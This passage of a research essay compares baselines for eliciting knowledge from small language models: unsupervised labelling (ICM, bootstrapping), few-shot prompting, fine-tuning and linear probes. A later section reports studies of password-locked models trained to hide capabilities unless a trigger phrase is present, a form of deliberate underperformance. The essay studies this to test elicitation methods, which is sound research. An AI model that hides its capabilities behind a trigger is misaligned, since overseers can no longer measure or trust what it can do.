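3. Show the model the labelled items as demonstrations, and give the new item the label that the model finds more probable.
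4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, so that the difference Δ is negative, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T).

T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted on the first step, 33% on the hundredth and 21% on the thousandth. Accepting some such changes early on helps the search escape poor starting labels.

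### Where the search needs in-context learning

Steps 3 to 5 rely on the model responding to demonstrations. To see what happens when a model doesn't respond to them, suppose two models score two labellings of the same four items, one entirely correct and one with two mistakes. Model R responds to the other labels, giving each listed label a probability of 0.8 when the others are all correct and 0.5 when some are wrong. Model U ignores the other labels and always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55.

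| Mutual predictability | All four correct | Two wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | −0.89 | −2.77 | 1.88 |
| Model U | −2.39 | −2.79 | 0.40 |

Model U's score still favours the correct labels, but only because U already gave them higher probability zero-shot. On a question where U gives the wrong label higher probability, the score would favour that label regardless of the other items. For a model like this, ICM uses a lot of compute to produce the model's zero-shot answers with the contradictions removed.

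The number of starting labels also matters. In preliminary tests, the model performed near chance when the search began with no labels, and the search often got stuck when it began with random labels or zero-shot predictions for every item. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also made all the starting labels wrong in a test of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and accuracy fell only moderately. The search may have corrected the wrong labels, but a model that ignored its demonstrations would be just as robust to them.

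All the labelled items have to fit into one prompt, which is impractical when each is thousands of tokens long. Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore replaced the demonstrations with fine-tuning for Claude models. This version divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on the labels for all but one part, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. They designed it for long inputs, but it also seems the better version to try on a small model that learns poorly from its prompt.

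### Results by model and size

This table gives accuracy in per cent for the Llama 3.1 base models. The GSM8K task here is to judge solutions to school maths problems, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The last two columns give accuracy for models fine-tuned on each kind of label.

| Task | Model | Zero-shot | ICM labels | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
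| GSM8K | 8B | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca | 70B | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human each) |

The Gender task is to choose which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for correct labels and about 60% for human annotators.

The GSM8K result shows that ICM can work on an 8B model. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels on the 8B model and about as well as them on the 70B model. However, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset uses the answer key. The rule requires all the false answers to a question to receive the same label, so one obviously false answer can determine the labels of the others. This could help both models, so their scores are weaker evidence of what either could do without the answer key.

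Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the fine-tuning version to train reward models, which score responses. With 5,000 preference pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4. ICM did slightly better than human labels on Haiku but worse on Sonnet. A larger model can therefore score higher with a method while falling further short of what good labels would achieve.

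Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, compared more model sizes, running two each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo-3, from 7B to 70B, on four datasets. They used ICM to label opinions and responses according to the values of a particular group, such as a country or political party, and then put these labels in a chat model's prompt. In most of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, ICM's labels gave the bulk of the improvement that correct labels gave.

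OLMo-3 7B scored lower with ICM demonstrations than zero-shot on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that the model is less capable than the method requires. They may be right, but the labels could have been poor, or the model could have been unable to use good ones. Only its score with correct labels would distinguish these explanations. On a dataset about preferred response styles, however, the smaller model in every family gained more than the larger one.

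### What random labels can do

Shrivastava and colleagues tested base models of two sizes to find out which parts of ICM produced its gains. They began with a few-shot prompt that randomly labelled half the demonstrations "True" and half "False". Such a prompt can still show the model the task and the form of the answer.

| Dataset | Model | Random labels vs zero-shot | Random labels vs correct labels |
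|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | About 10 points higher | Levelled off near 61%, against about 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | About 13 points higher | Lower |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | Significantly higher | Within 1 point |
| Gender | Llama 3.1 70B | Significantly lower | Lower |

On the three main datasets, random few-shot recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled demonstrations. Fine-tuning on labels made with this baseline recovered 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. (Gender can't be part of the first range, because a score below zero-shot would be a negative recovery.)

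The GSM8K figures imply a zero-shot accuracy of about 51%. Demonstrations with random labels raised accuracy by 10 points, and correct labels raised it by another 7. An 8B base model therefore benefited both from seeing demonstrations and from the information in their labels. This is better evidence for alignment testbeds than success on bit strings, because the model had to judge an answer.

On Alpaca, one demonstration with a random label was almost as good as a prompt full of correctly labelled ones, even for a 70B model. Alpaca is the dataset closest to the chat testbed that the automated researchers used with Qwen3-4B-Base. If the 4B model behaves similarly, correctly labelled demonstrations may be little better than randomly labelled ones, but either kind could do much better than a zero-shot prompt. Trying one randomly labelled demonstration would be a very easy first test.

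The 70B model did worse on Gender because the labels were random. Correct labels raised its accuracy from about 75% to 78%, and using its own predictions as labels worked equally well. Zero-shot accuracy was already high, so the demonstrations could help little by clarifying the task, and half of their labels were misleading. Larger models also tend to follow prompt labels more closely, which may have made the harm worse, although one task is not enough to establish this.

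Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run any of the four datasets on both model sizes, so their results can't separate the effect of size from that of the task. The results do show that demonstrations can help a small model and can mislead a large one.

### Bootstrapping from the model's own answers

To get past the limit of random labels, Shrivastava and colleagues used the model's predictions as labels for the next prompt. For few-shot prompting, their standard version works like this:

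1. Ask the model to label some training items zero-shot.
2. Choose eight of these items, four that it labelled true and four that it labelled false, and use them as demonstrations to label a new set of items.
3. Build a 128-shot prompt from the new labels, again with equal numbers of each, and use it on the test questions.

On GSM8K, bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference. The zero-shot labels were right only about half the time, so the first round was probably similar to using random labels. This would still raise accuracy to around 60%, giving the second round somewhat better labels. More rounds, or more demonstrations in the last round, added at most 1 or 2 points.

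Keeping only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after several. Consistency checks were more useful. On Alpaca, for example, the model judges "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" separately, and the check marks the claim the model is more confident in as true and the other as false. Bootstrapping with these checks recovered 83–100% of the few-shot gap and 91–99% of the fine-tuning gap.

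These methods are likely to make the labels more predictable from one another, because each new label comes from a model that has just read the existing ones, though they don't optimise mutual predictability directly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues more broadly, on theoretical grounds, that bootstrapping and ICM optimise the same objective, exactly or approximately, and that they succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. If so, better search alone would not help a model that starts with a poor approximation of the task.

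The small training sets, of about 2,000 items, also favoured the unsupervised methods. With about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger runs taught the model something new, which methods that only elicit existing knowledge could not match.

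### Cost and failed reproductions

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to rerun ICM with better prompts, without the trailing space described earlier, but they could not reproduce the original results. With the released code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search labelled all 256 items. On Gender, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. They confirmed their settings with Wen, Ankner and colleagues, and say other researchers had similar trouble.

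Stopping the search at its peak would have given better scores, but finding the peak requires the correct labels that the method is supposed to do without. The failures don't show that the published results were wrong. One of the original researchers replicated the findings with different code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Mahbub and colleagues later used ICM on six models. Shi Feng co-wrote both papers, so the later one isn't fully independent. Even so, a poor ICM score on a small model could come from an unstable search, weak in-context learning, or both.

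ICM also takes a lot of compute, because checking one new label means predicting every label already in the set. Building a set of n items takes an average of about n/2 model runs per item, so the total grows with n². For 256 items, the total is at least 33,000 runs, and more in practice, because the search usually needs several attempts per item. A round of bootstrapping takes only one run per item.

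| Method on Llama 3.1 70B | Items labelled | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 256 | Hours on four H200 processors |
| Bootstrapping, up to 128 demonstrations | 1,000 | About 40 minutes |
| Few-shot or bootstrapping, up to 32 demonstrations | 1,000 | A few minutes |

At these costs, there is little reason to publish an ICM result without random and bootstrapped few-shot scores next to it.

### Misleading features

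GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA are favourable tests because they have roughly equal numbers of true and false items, every item has an answer, and correctness is probably the most obvious difference between true and false items. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and used them to test zero-shot, random, bootstrapped and golden few-shot prompts alongside several kinds of probe.

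Canavan and colleagues first used Llama 3.1 8B to decide which of two GSM8K solutions was correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When one solution's punctuation was changed instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when its tense was changed, most stayed within 2 points. They suggest that the professor's opinion was the more salient feature, so the methods were more likely to pick it up instead of correctness.

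Bootstrapping can make this worse. Suppose the model's zero-shot answers agree with the professor 65% of the time and with the truth 55% of the time. When these answers become labels, the demonstrations fit the rule "agree with the professor" better than the rule "choose the correct solution", so the model may agree with the professor more often in the next round. ICM has the same weakness, since labels that always agree with the professor would be easy to predict from one another. Random labels don't favour either rule, so random few-shot is still a useful comparison when bootstrapping fails.

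Real datasets caused similar problems. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking site were accurate, predictions from every prompting method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped few-shot was the exception, so prompting a model with its own labels doesn't always lead it to the wrong feature.

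### Imbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Some important uses involve detecting rare events. Canavan and colleagues tested this case with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Only a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers did, with 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but it scored 0.67 on the 8B model.

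Bootstrapping with equal numbers of each label in the prompt can force wrong labels when one class is rare. A training set of 1,000 sequences, 1% of them malicious, contains only ten malicious sequences. A prompt with 32 demonstrations would have 16 labeled malicious, so at least six of those labels would be wrong. Using the predicted proportions would avoid forcing these mistakes, but the prompt might then contain only one label.

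Scores were already low with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues blame distracting features, such as sequence length. The prompt may also have contributed. It used the special markers of Llama's chat format, and the base models had presumably seen few conversations in that format. These results are therefore weaker evidence about few-shot prompting in general than the GSM8K results, which came from prompts in ordinary text.

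In the last test, Llama 3.1 70B judged a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about opinions, which have no correct answer. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths items:

$$ \text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2} $$

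Here G is the set of scores for maths, P is the set of scores for political opinions, and μ is the mean of each set. If both sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If the means are equal but the variance is 4 for maths and 0.25 for politics, the result is 94%.

Every method that worked without correct labels for the task scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped few-shot ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. The procedure risks this because each round turns an uncertain prediction into a firm "True" or "False" before showing it to the model again. For the golden prompt, they labelled the opinions "indeterminate", an option the bootstrapped prompt lacked.

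### When golden few-shot is a poor ceiling

Shrivastava and colleagues measured the first of their gaps from zero-shot accuracy to golden few-shot accuracy, so their recovery figures can be written as

$$ \text{recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{golden few-shot} - \text{zero-shot}} $$

This measure differs from PGR, which starts from the weak supervisor's score and uses a fine-tuned ceiling. It measures how much of the benefit of correct demonstrations a method gets without the labels, not how much of the model's knowledge the method has brought out.

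On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B reached about 68% accuracy with correct demonstrations in the prompt and 78% after Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct labels. From a zero-shot accuracy of 51%, a prompt that scored 66% would close 88% of the gap to the prompt with correct demonstrations but only 56% of the gap to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have taught the model part of the difference, so neither percentage exactly measures the share of the model's knowledge that the prompt elicited.

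The two ceilings would be further apart in a model that learned less from its prompt. The next table has the same zero-shot score (51%) and fine-tuned score (78%), but its other scores are invented.

| Golden few-shot | New method | Recovered, golden few-shot ceiling | Recovered, fine-tuned ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 66% | 88% | 56% |
| 53% | 53% | 100% | 7% |
| 49% | 47% | 200% | −15% |

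In the second row, the method matches the ceiling only because correct demonstrations hardly help the model. In the third row, correct demonstrations hurt the model, so a method that scores 4 points below zero-shot appears to recover twice the gap. Papers should therefore report the scores as well as the percentage, and shouldn't calculate the percentage when golden few-shot is no better than zero-shot.

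Even in a model that does learn from its prompt, other labels can work better than correct ones. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's labels did so in eight of their 24 combinations. They also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but with the mistakes placed at random. With Llama 3.1 70B, these scored about eight points lower than ICM's labels on both opinion surveys. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found a similar difference and suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task.

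Golden few-shot can also match random few-shot when the model still has a lot to learn about the task. This happened on Alpaca, where fine-tuning on about 30,000 correct labels gave roughly 10 points more than fine-tuning on 2,000.

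## Choosing between few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and probes as a baseline

A researcher with sixteen correctly labeled examples can put them in a prompt, fine-tune the model on them, or use them to train a linear probe on the model's activations. Only prompting requires the model to learn in context, which small base models do unreliably.

To build a probe, the experimenter runs each labelled question through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activations at one layer and one token position. If h is this list of numbers, the probe predicts

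$$ P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}} $$

Training determines the constant c and the weights w, one for each number in h. The experimenter also has to choose the layer and position, which takes extra labels. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes training a separate probe for every combination and running only the selected one on the test set, once. In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers, so a probe can fit almost any sixteen labels perfectly, even random ones, and only its accuracy on new questions is informative.

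| Baseline | Labels used | Compute | Needs in-context learning | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | One short run per question | No | The model misses the task or prefers one answer |
| Few-shot prompt | A few to about 100, in the prompt | No training, but a long prompt for every question | Yes | The model ignores the labels, or its score depends on order and format |
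| Fine-tuning on the same labels | The same, plus some for choosing settings | A short training run, then one short run per question | No | Overfitting, large differences between runs, or teaching the task |
| Linear probe | The same, plus some for choosing a layer | One short run per question, and seconds of fitting | No | The probe finds another feature that fits the labels, or misses a non-linear one |

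Few-shot prompting can take more compute than fine-tuning. Suppose each item is 200 tokens long and there are 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test questions. The few-shot prompts total 3.4 million tokens, while forty training passes over the 16 examples total 128,000. Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as reading, so fine-tuning and then testing without demonstrations takes about as much compute as reading 584,000 tokens. Caching the shared demonstrations so they are processed only once removes most of this difference. Few-shot prompting is still simpler, because it has no training settings and needs only token probabilities.

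### Comparisons at matched sizes

Several studies before 2023 concluded that few-shot prompting generalises better than fine-tuning to unfamiliar kinds of question. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most such comparisons used a much larger model for prompting (such as GPT-3 175B) than for fine-tuning (such as RoBERTa-large, with 350 million parameters). The larger model might have done better with either method.

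They therefore ran few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same seven OPT base models from Meta, giving each method 16 examples. In both tasks, RTE and a two-label version of MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuned and prompted models both answered with the tokens "Yes" and "No", so fine-tuning did not have the advantage that a new output layer gave it in the original weak-to-strong experiment.

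Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same on ordinary test questions. The harder test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that mislead a model relying on shared words. For example, "The cat chased the dog" and "The dog chased the cat" have the same words, but neither follows from the other. This table gives fine-tuning's lead over few-shot prompting on HANS, in percentage points.

| Source of the 16 examples | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B |
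|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +12 | +11 | −2 |
| MNLI | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +9 | +8 | 0 |

Fine-tuning helped most at 6.7B and 13B. With RTE examples, the average score of prompted models was the same from 125M to 6.7B and improved only at 13B. Comparing models of different sizes in the same experiment reproduces the older conclusion, since the prompted 30B model beat the fine-tuned 125M model by 11 points. Results were similar for five Pythia models on RTE. Fine-tuning was ahead by 2 points at 410M, 5 at 1.4B, 8 at 6.9B and 6 at 12B, and the two methods tied at 2.8B.

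Neither method was reliable. On a third task, recognising paraphrased questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common label. The fine-tuning runs also used more than 16 labels, because Mosbach and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on a validation set. In a separate test on OPT 13B, they needed only 50 labelled HANS questions to identify the versions that generalised well. A baseline described as fine-tuning on 16 labels may therefore use 66. A fair few-shot prompt would also get 66, using 16 as demonstrations and 50 to choose their order and format.

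Fine-tuning on 16 examples worked better with the language model's own output layer than with a new one. LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, did about as well as full fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning baseline can use less compute and still be strong.

### Results on newer small models

Few-shot prompting did better than fine-tuning in a comparison on open-ended writing. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same examples of questions with good answers for both methods. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

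On the first turn, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. So an 8B base model can make good use of a prompt, but the demonstrations contributed only a small part of the prompted score. With suitable decoding settings, Mistral scored 6.61 out of 10 without demonstrations and 7.00 with three.

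Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where adding demonstrations eventually made the prompted models score lower than the unprompted ones. Each demonstration had only one turn, so none showed how to answer a follow-up. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a second turn to three of them, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A researcher who tried only the first prompt would have attributed a problem with the examples to few-shot prompting itself.

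For tasks with fixed answers, fine-tuning tends to overtake prompting sooner. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning was often ahead with only 10 to 100 examples, even when compared with the best few-shot score from seven prompt lengths. It also found that fine-tuning models on prompts that contained demonstrations consistently matched or beat the better of prompting and fine-tuning alone. This combination is therefore a strong baseline for anyone with a few dozen labels.

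*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) puts the crossover even earlier. Prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct beat two fine-tuning methods by a wide margin on AGNews and TREC, but mainly with two or three examples of each label. One of the fine-tuning methods, SetFit, used a much smaller model, so the comparison has the mismatch in model size that Mosbach and colleagues identified. In *MELABenchv1* (2025), however, prompted models did much worse than smaller fine-tuned ones on most of the Maltese tasks, even with a demonstration in the prompt. Model size can't explain the fine-tuned models' advantage, but they presumably had many more labeled examples.

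Small models are at less of a disadvantage with fine-tuning than with in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on artificial languages that the models can't have seen in pretraining. With enough fine-tuning, larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones. In-context learning improved with size in most model families, though a medium-sized model did best in a few.

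### Languages a model barely knows

Fine-tuning isn't always the stronger baseline in a small model, however. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2025) tested 20 languages that are rare in pretraining data. The task was to sort short texts into seven topics, and always naming the most common topic would score 25%. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, in per cent. In the last column, the prompt included a similar sentence with its English translation but no topic label.

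| Language | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot with a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nko | 13.2 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 41.7 |
| Santali | 14.7 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 50.5 |
| Dzongkha | 12.7 | 20.6 | 62.7 | 25.0 |
| Wolof | 44.1 | 53.9 | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Kazakh | 59.8 | 73.5 | 82.4 | 50.0 |
| Urdu | 61.8 | 66.2 | 85.8 | 58.8 |

Fine-tuning did best, followed by few-shot prompting, in languages the model could already partly process, such as Kazakh and Urdu. For Nko and Santali, whose scripts the model could barely process, fine-tuning overfitted early in training and did worse than few-shot prompting. An unlabelled translation helped more than either method. Dzongkha is an exception, possibly because the tokenizer handles its script better.

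Fine-tuning used all 701 training examples, while the prompts contained only a handful, so part of fine-tuning's lead in Kazakh must come from the extra labels. The few-shot scores for Nko and Santali may overstate how well the models understand those languages, because Li, Zhao and Scarton chose demonstrations that shared words with the question. A model could copy the topic of a similar text without understanding either one. All three models in the study were instruction-tuned, so its results may not carry over to base models.

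On a harder reading test, three demonstrations lowered the same Llama model's accuracy in 8 of 11 languages, while fine-tuning raised it in 10. For a 3B model, few-shot prompting can be a weaker baseline than zero-shot prompting, so a paper that reports only one may be comparing against the weaker baseline.

### What a linear probe adds

A probe works even if the model gives the answer tokens little probability, which makes it attractive for small base models. Probes also seem to work on preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode preference information, and uses probes to extend a small set of preference labels to more data. If a probe scores 75% on a testbed and a few-shot prompt scores 55%, the activations probably contain information that the prompt failed to elicit.

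A low probe score is harder to interpret. In one experiment in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would answer correctly after long reasoning. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 0.76 on the same activations. Much of the information was in the activations but not in a linear form. In the simpler settings tested, the linear probe did about as well as the network. GPT-OSS-20B is also neither small nor a base model.

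A high probe score can also mislead. With few labels, a probe can easily fit a feature such as answer length that happens to separate the training examples. Even a probe that finds the right feature shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when it answers.

### The case for reporting a weak few-shot score

Once a testbed has a zero-shot script, adding demonstrations takes little work. Few-shot prompting is also the baseline readers know best, and many papers include it, so a few-shot score makes testbeds easier to compare.

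More importantly, leaving out the few-shot baseline hides how much a new method improves on prompting. As the earlier weak-to-strong examples showed, the same score can mean a large lead over a prompt or none at all. Stating that the model is too weak for few-shot prompting, as was done for the 2026 automated weak-to-strong experiments, does not replace reporting the few-shot score.

Using few-shot prompting as the only baseline in a small model is a worse mistake, because almost any working method may beat it. With OPT 6.7B and 16 RTE examples, a new method could have beaten few-shot prompting on HANS by 8 points and still been 4 points behind plain fine-tuning. The few-shot score also depends on both what the model knows and how well it learns from a prompt, so testing whether a method brings out more knowledge requires at least one baseline that doesn't rely on in-context learning.

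A researcher can still report a baseline known to be poor without letting readers take it for a serious competitor, by saying plainly that it failed and putting a stronger baseline beside it.

### Teaching a task or revealing knowledge

The main objection to fine-tuning as a baseline is that it might teach the model the task. If a fine-tuned model scores 75% and a prompted one scores 55%, some of the 20-point difference may come from what the fine-tuned model learned from the labels. In that case, beating the prompt would be enough to show elicitation, and expecting an elicitation method to match the fine-tuned model would be unfair.

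The strength of the objection depends on the number of labels. A choice between A and B carries at most one bit of information, so sixteen labels carry at most 16 bits. This is enough to pick out one of 65,536 rules if the model can already represent the rule, but far too little to build a notion of helpfulness from nothing. The same argument doesn't apply to thirty thousand labels, and the unsupervised methods described in the previous section performed worse than fine-tuning on a training set of that size.

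However, even a few labels can teach a model something new. For example, being able to recognize poems that mention the sun doesn't give a model the information that a particular person prefers them, but sixteen labelled pairs might. The same objection applies to golden few-shot prompting, where those pairs are demonstrations in the prompt. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation, but researchers haven't yet agreed on a test.

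In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, including versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. Across tasks, the tuned models' performance correlated significantly with the base models' few-shot performance. The researchers conclude that pretraining limits both kinds of model, which fits the view that fine-tuning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. But the correlation could also arise if tasks that are easier to do from a few-shot prompt are also easier to learn through fine-tuning.

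### Password-locked models

A cleaner test needs a model with a capability that the experimenter knows about in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by hiding capabilities on purpose. For maths, the procedure was:

1. Start with DeepSeek Math 7B, which can solve many of the problems, and a much weaker model, Pythia 1B.
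2. Fine-tune the DeepSeek model to answer as well as it can when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weak model's answers when it doesn't. The password was an ordinary sentence placed before and after the problem.
3. Try to restore the good answers without using the password, and compare the result with the score when the password is present.

Unlike an ordinary testbed, a password-locked model has a known performance ceiling, which is its score with the password. The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is therefore a version of the performance gap recovered (PGR), in which the locked model's score replaces the weak supervisor's and the score with the password is the ceiling.

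Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions required far more demonstrations.

| Task | Locked model | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Close to the password score with very few demonstrations |
| Maths problems | DeepSeek Math 7B | Close to the password score with very few demonstrations |
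| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Quick gains, but well short of the password score |
| MMLU exam questions | Mistral 7B | Most of the hidden performance, after a few hundred demonstrations |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more examples because each one supplies only a letter, whereas a written solution contains much more information and is harder to memorise. This matters for alignment testbeds because most of them require a choice between two answers. Fine-tuning on sixteen such labels could fail to bring out a capability the model has, so a low score would not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

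Three results make it unlikely that the demonstrations taught the skill again. Pythia 1B was still very bad at maths after training on the strong model's solutions to about 1,250 problems, so a handful of solutions is not normally enough to teach the subject. Demonstrations from one area of maths also restored performance in the others. And when one model was locked on both maths and code, demonstrations of either task helped restore the other, even though a program is very unlikely to have taught it geometry.

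The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, lifted the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below the score they reached with the password, regardless of the number of answers. A weak-to-strong student could similarly have the knowledge but fall short of its ceiling.

For the maths model, prompts with one to ten correct demonstrations did not unlock the capability at all. This does not prove that fine-tuning elicits more than few-shot prompting in general, because the locking process had trained the model to answer badly whenever the password was missing. Greenblatt and colleagues say that these models are a poor test of prompting. The result does show that a model can have a capability that ordinary few-shot prompts fail to reveal but a little training restores.

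Natural failures may also be harder to repair. The locked models had recently practised the good behaviour, which probably made it easy to bring back. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning. Some locks could also be partly undone without good demonstrations. Training on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, though much less than training on good demonstrations did.

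Experiments with password-locked models show that fine-tuning on a few examples can reveal a capability without teaching it. This partly addresses the objection that fine-tuning teaches the task, but it doesn't prove that any particular gain on an ordinary testbed is elicitation. A score that jumps with the first few labels and then levels off looks like elicitation, whereas one that keeps rising over thousands of labels probably includes some teaching. Reporting a fine-tuning baseline at several training-set sizes would let readers see which is happening.

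### Which baseline for which experiment

A baseline should use only labels that the new method could also use. If a method works without labels, fine-tuning on correct labels is a reference point that the method doesn't have to beat. Whether few-shot prompting is a baseline or a reference point depends on the method and on whether the model learns from demonstrations.

| Experiment | Main baseline | Role of few-shot prompting |
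|---|---|---|
| A label-free or prompt-based method, on a model that improves with correct demonstrations | Few-shot prompting with random labels or the model's own | Main baseline |
| Open-ended answers with up to about 30 good examples | Few-shot prompting with those examples | Main baseline |
| Training on a weak supervisor's labels | Fine-tuning on the same labels | Secondary, with the supervisor's labels in the prompt |
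| A method that uses dozens of correct labels or more | Fine-tuning on the same labels | Secondary |
| A method that reads activations and uses labels | A linear probe trained on the same labels | Secondary |
| Any method, on a model that correct demonstrations don't help | Fine-tuning or a probe if the method uses labels, otherwise the best zero-shot prompt | Reported failure |

The evidence for the second row comes from only two base models, with 7B and 8B parameters, so a fine-tuning score is still worth adding there. With fewer than about ten labels for a classification task, few-shot prompting may beat fine-tuning, so it makes sense to run both and use the better one as the main baseline.

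A paper that reports a failure should give the few-shot score with correct labels next to the zero-shot score, along with the prompt and the number of demonstrations. If a 4B model scores 58% with no demonstrations and 57% with 64 correctly labeled ones, readers can see that few-shot prompting was a weak baseline on this testbed and that a method built on in-context learning was unlikely to work there either.

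## Deciding whether an elicitation method was fairly tested

If a new method scores 54% on a choice between two answers in a 4B base model, it may simply be a bad method. But a broken prompt would give the same score, and so would a model that can't use demonstrations or knows nothing about the task. A few extra runs can separate these explanations, provided that researchers do them before comparing methods:

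1. Divide the labelled data into separate sets for trying things out, choosing settings and making the final comparison.
2. Check that the model can learn from demonstrations in this prompt format.
3. Check that at least one method can get good answers to the real task from the model.
4. Give the new method and its baselines the same labels and the same amount of tuning.
5. Run each of them once on the final set, and report the differences with error bars.

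### Positive controls for in-context learning

A positive control is a test that should succeed if the setup works. The control line on a home Covid test is an example, and if it doesn't appear, a negative result is meaningless. For few-shot prompting, the simplest control is an easy task in the same layout as the real one. The experimenter keeps each question and its good answer, and replaces the bad answer with an answer to some other question. A base model with a few billion parameters should pick the on-topic answer almost every time. This control needs no human labels, because the experimenter builds the pairs.

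METR (2024), which measures what AI systems can do, treats low success on easy tasks as a sign that something may be wrong with the elicitation. Its guidelines, which it calls informed guesses, also separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A bug fix or a little training removes spurious failures on nearly every task, whereas real failures have no obvious fix. A stray space at the end of the prompt causes a spurious failure, and researchers should remove it before measuring anything else.

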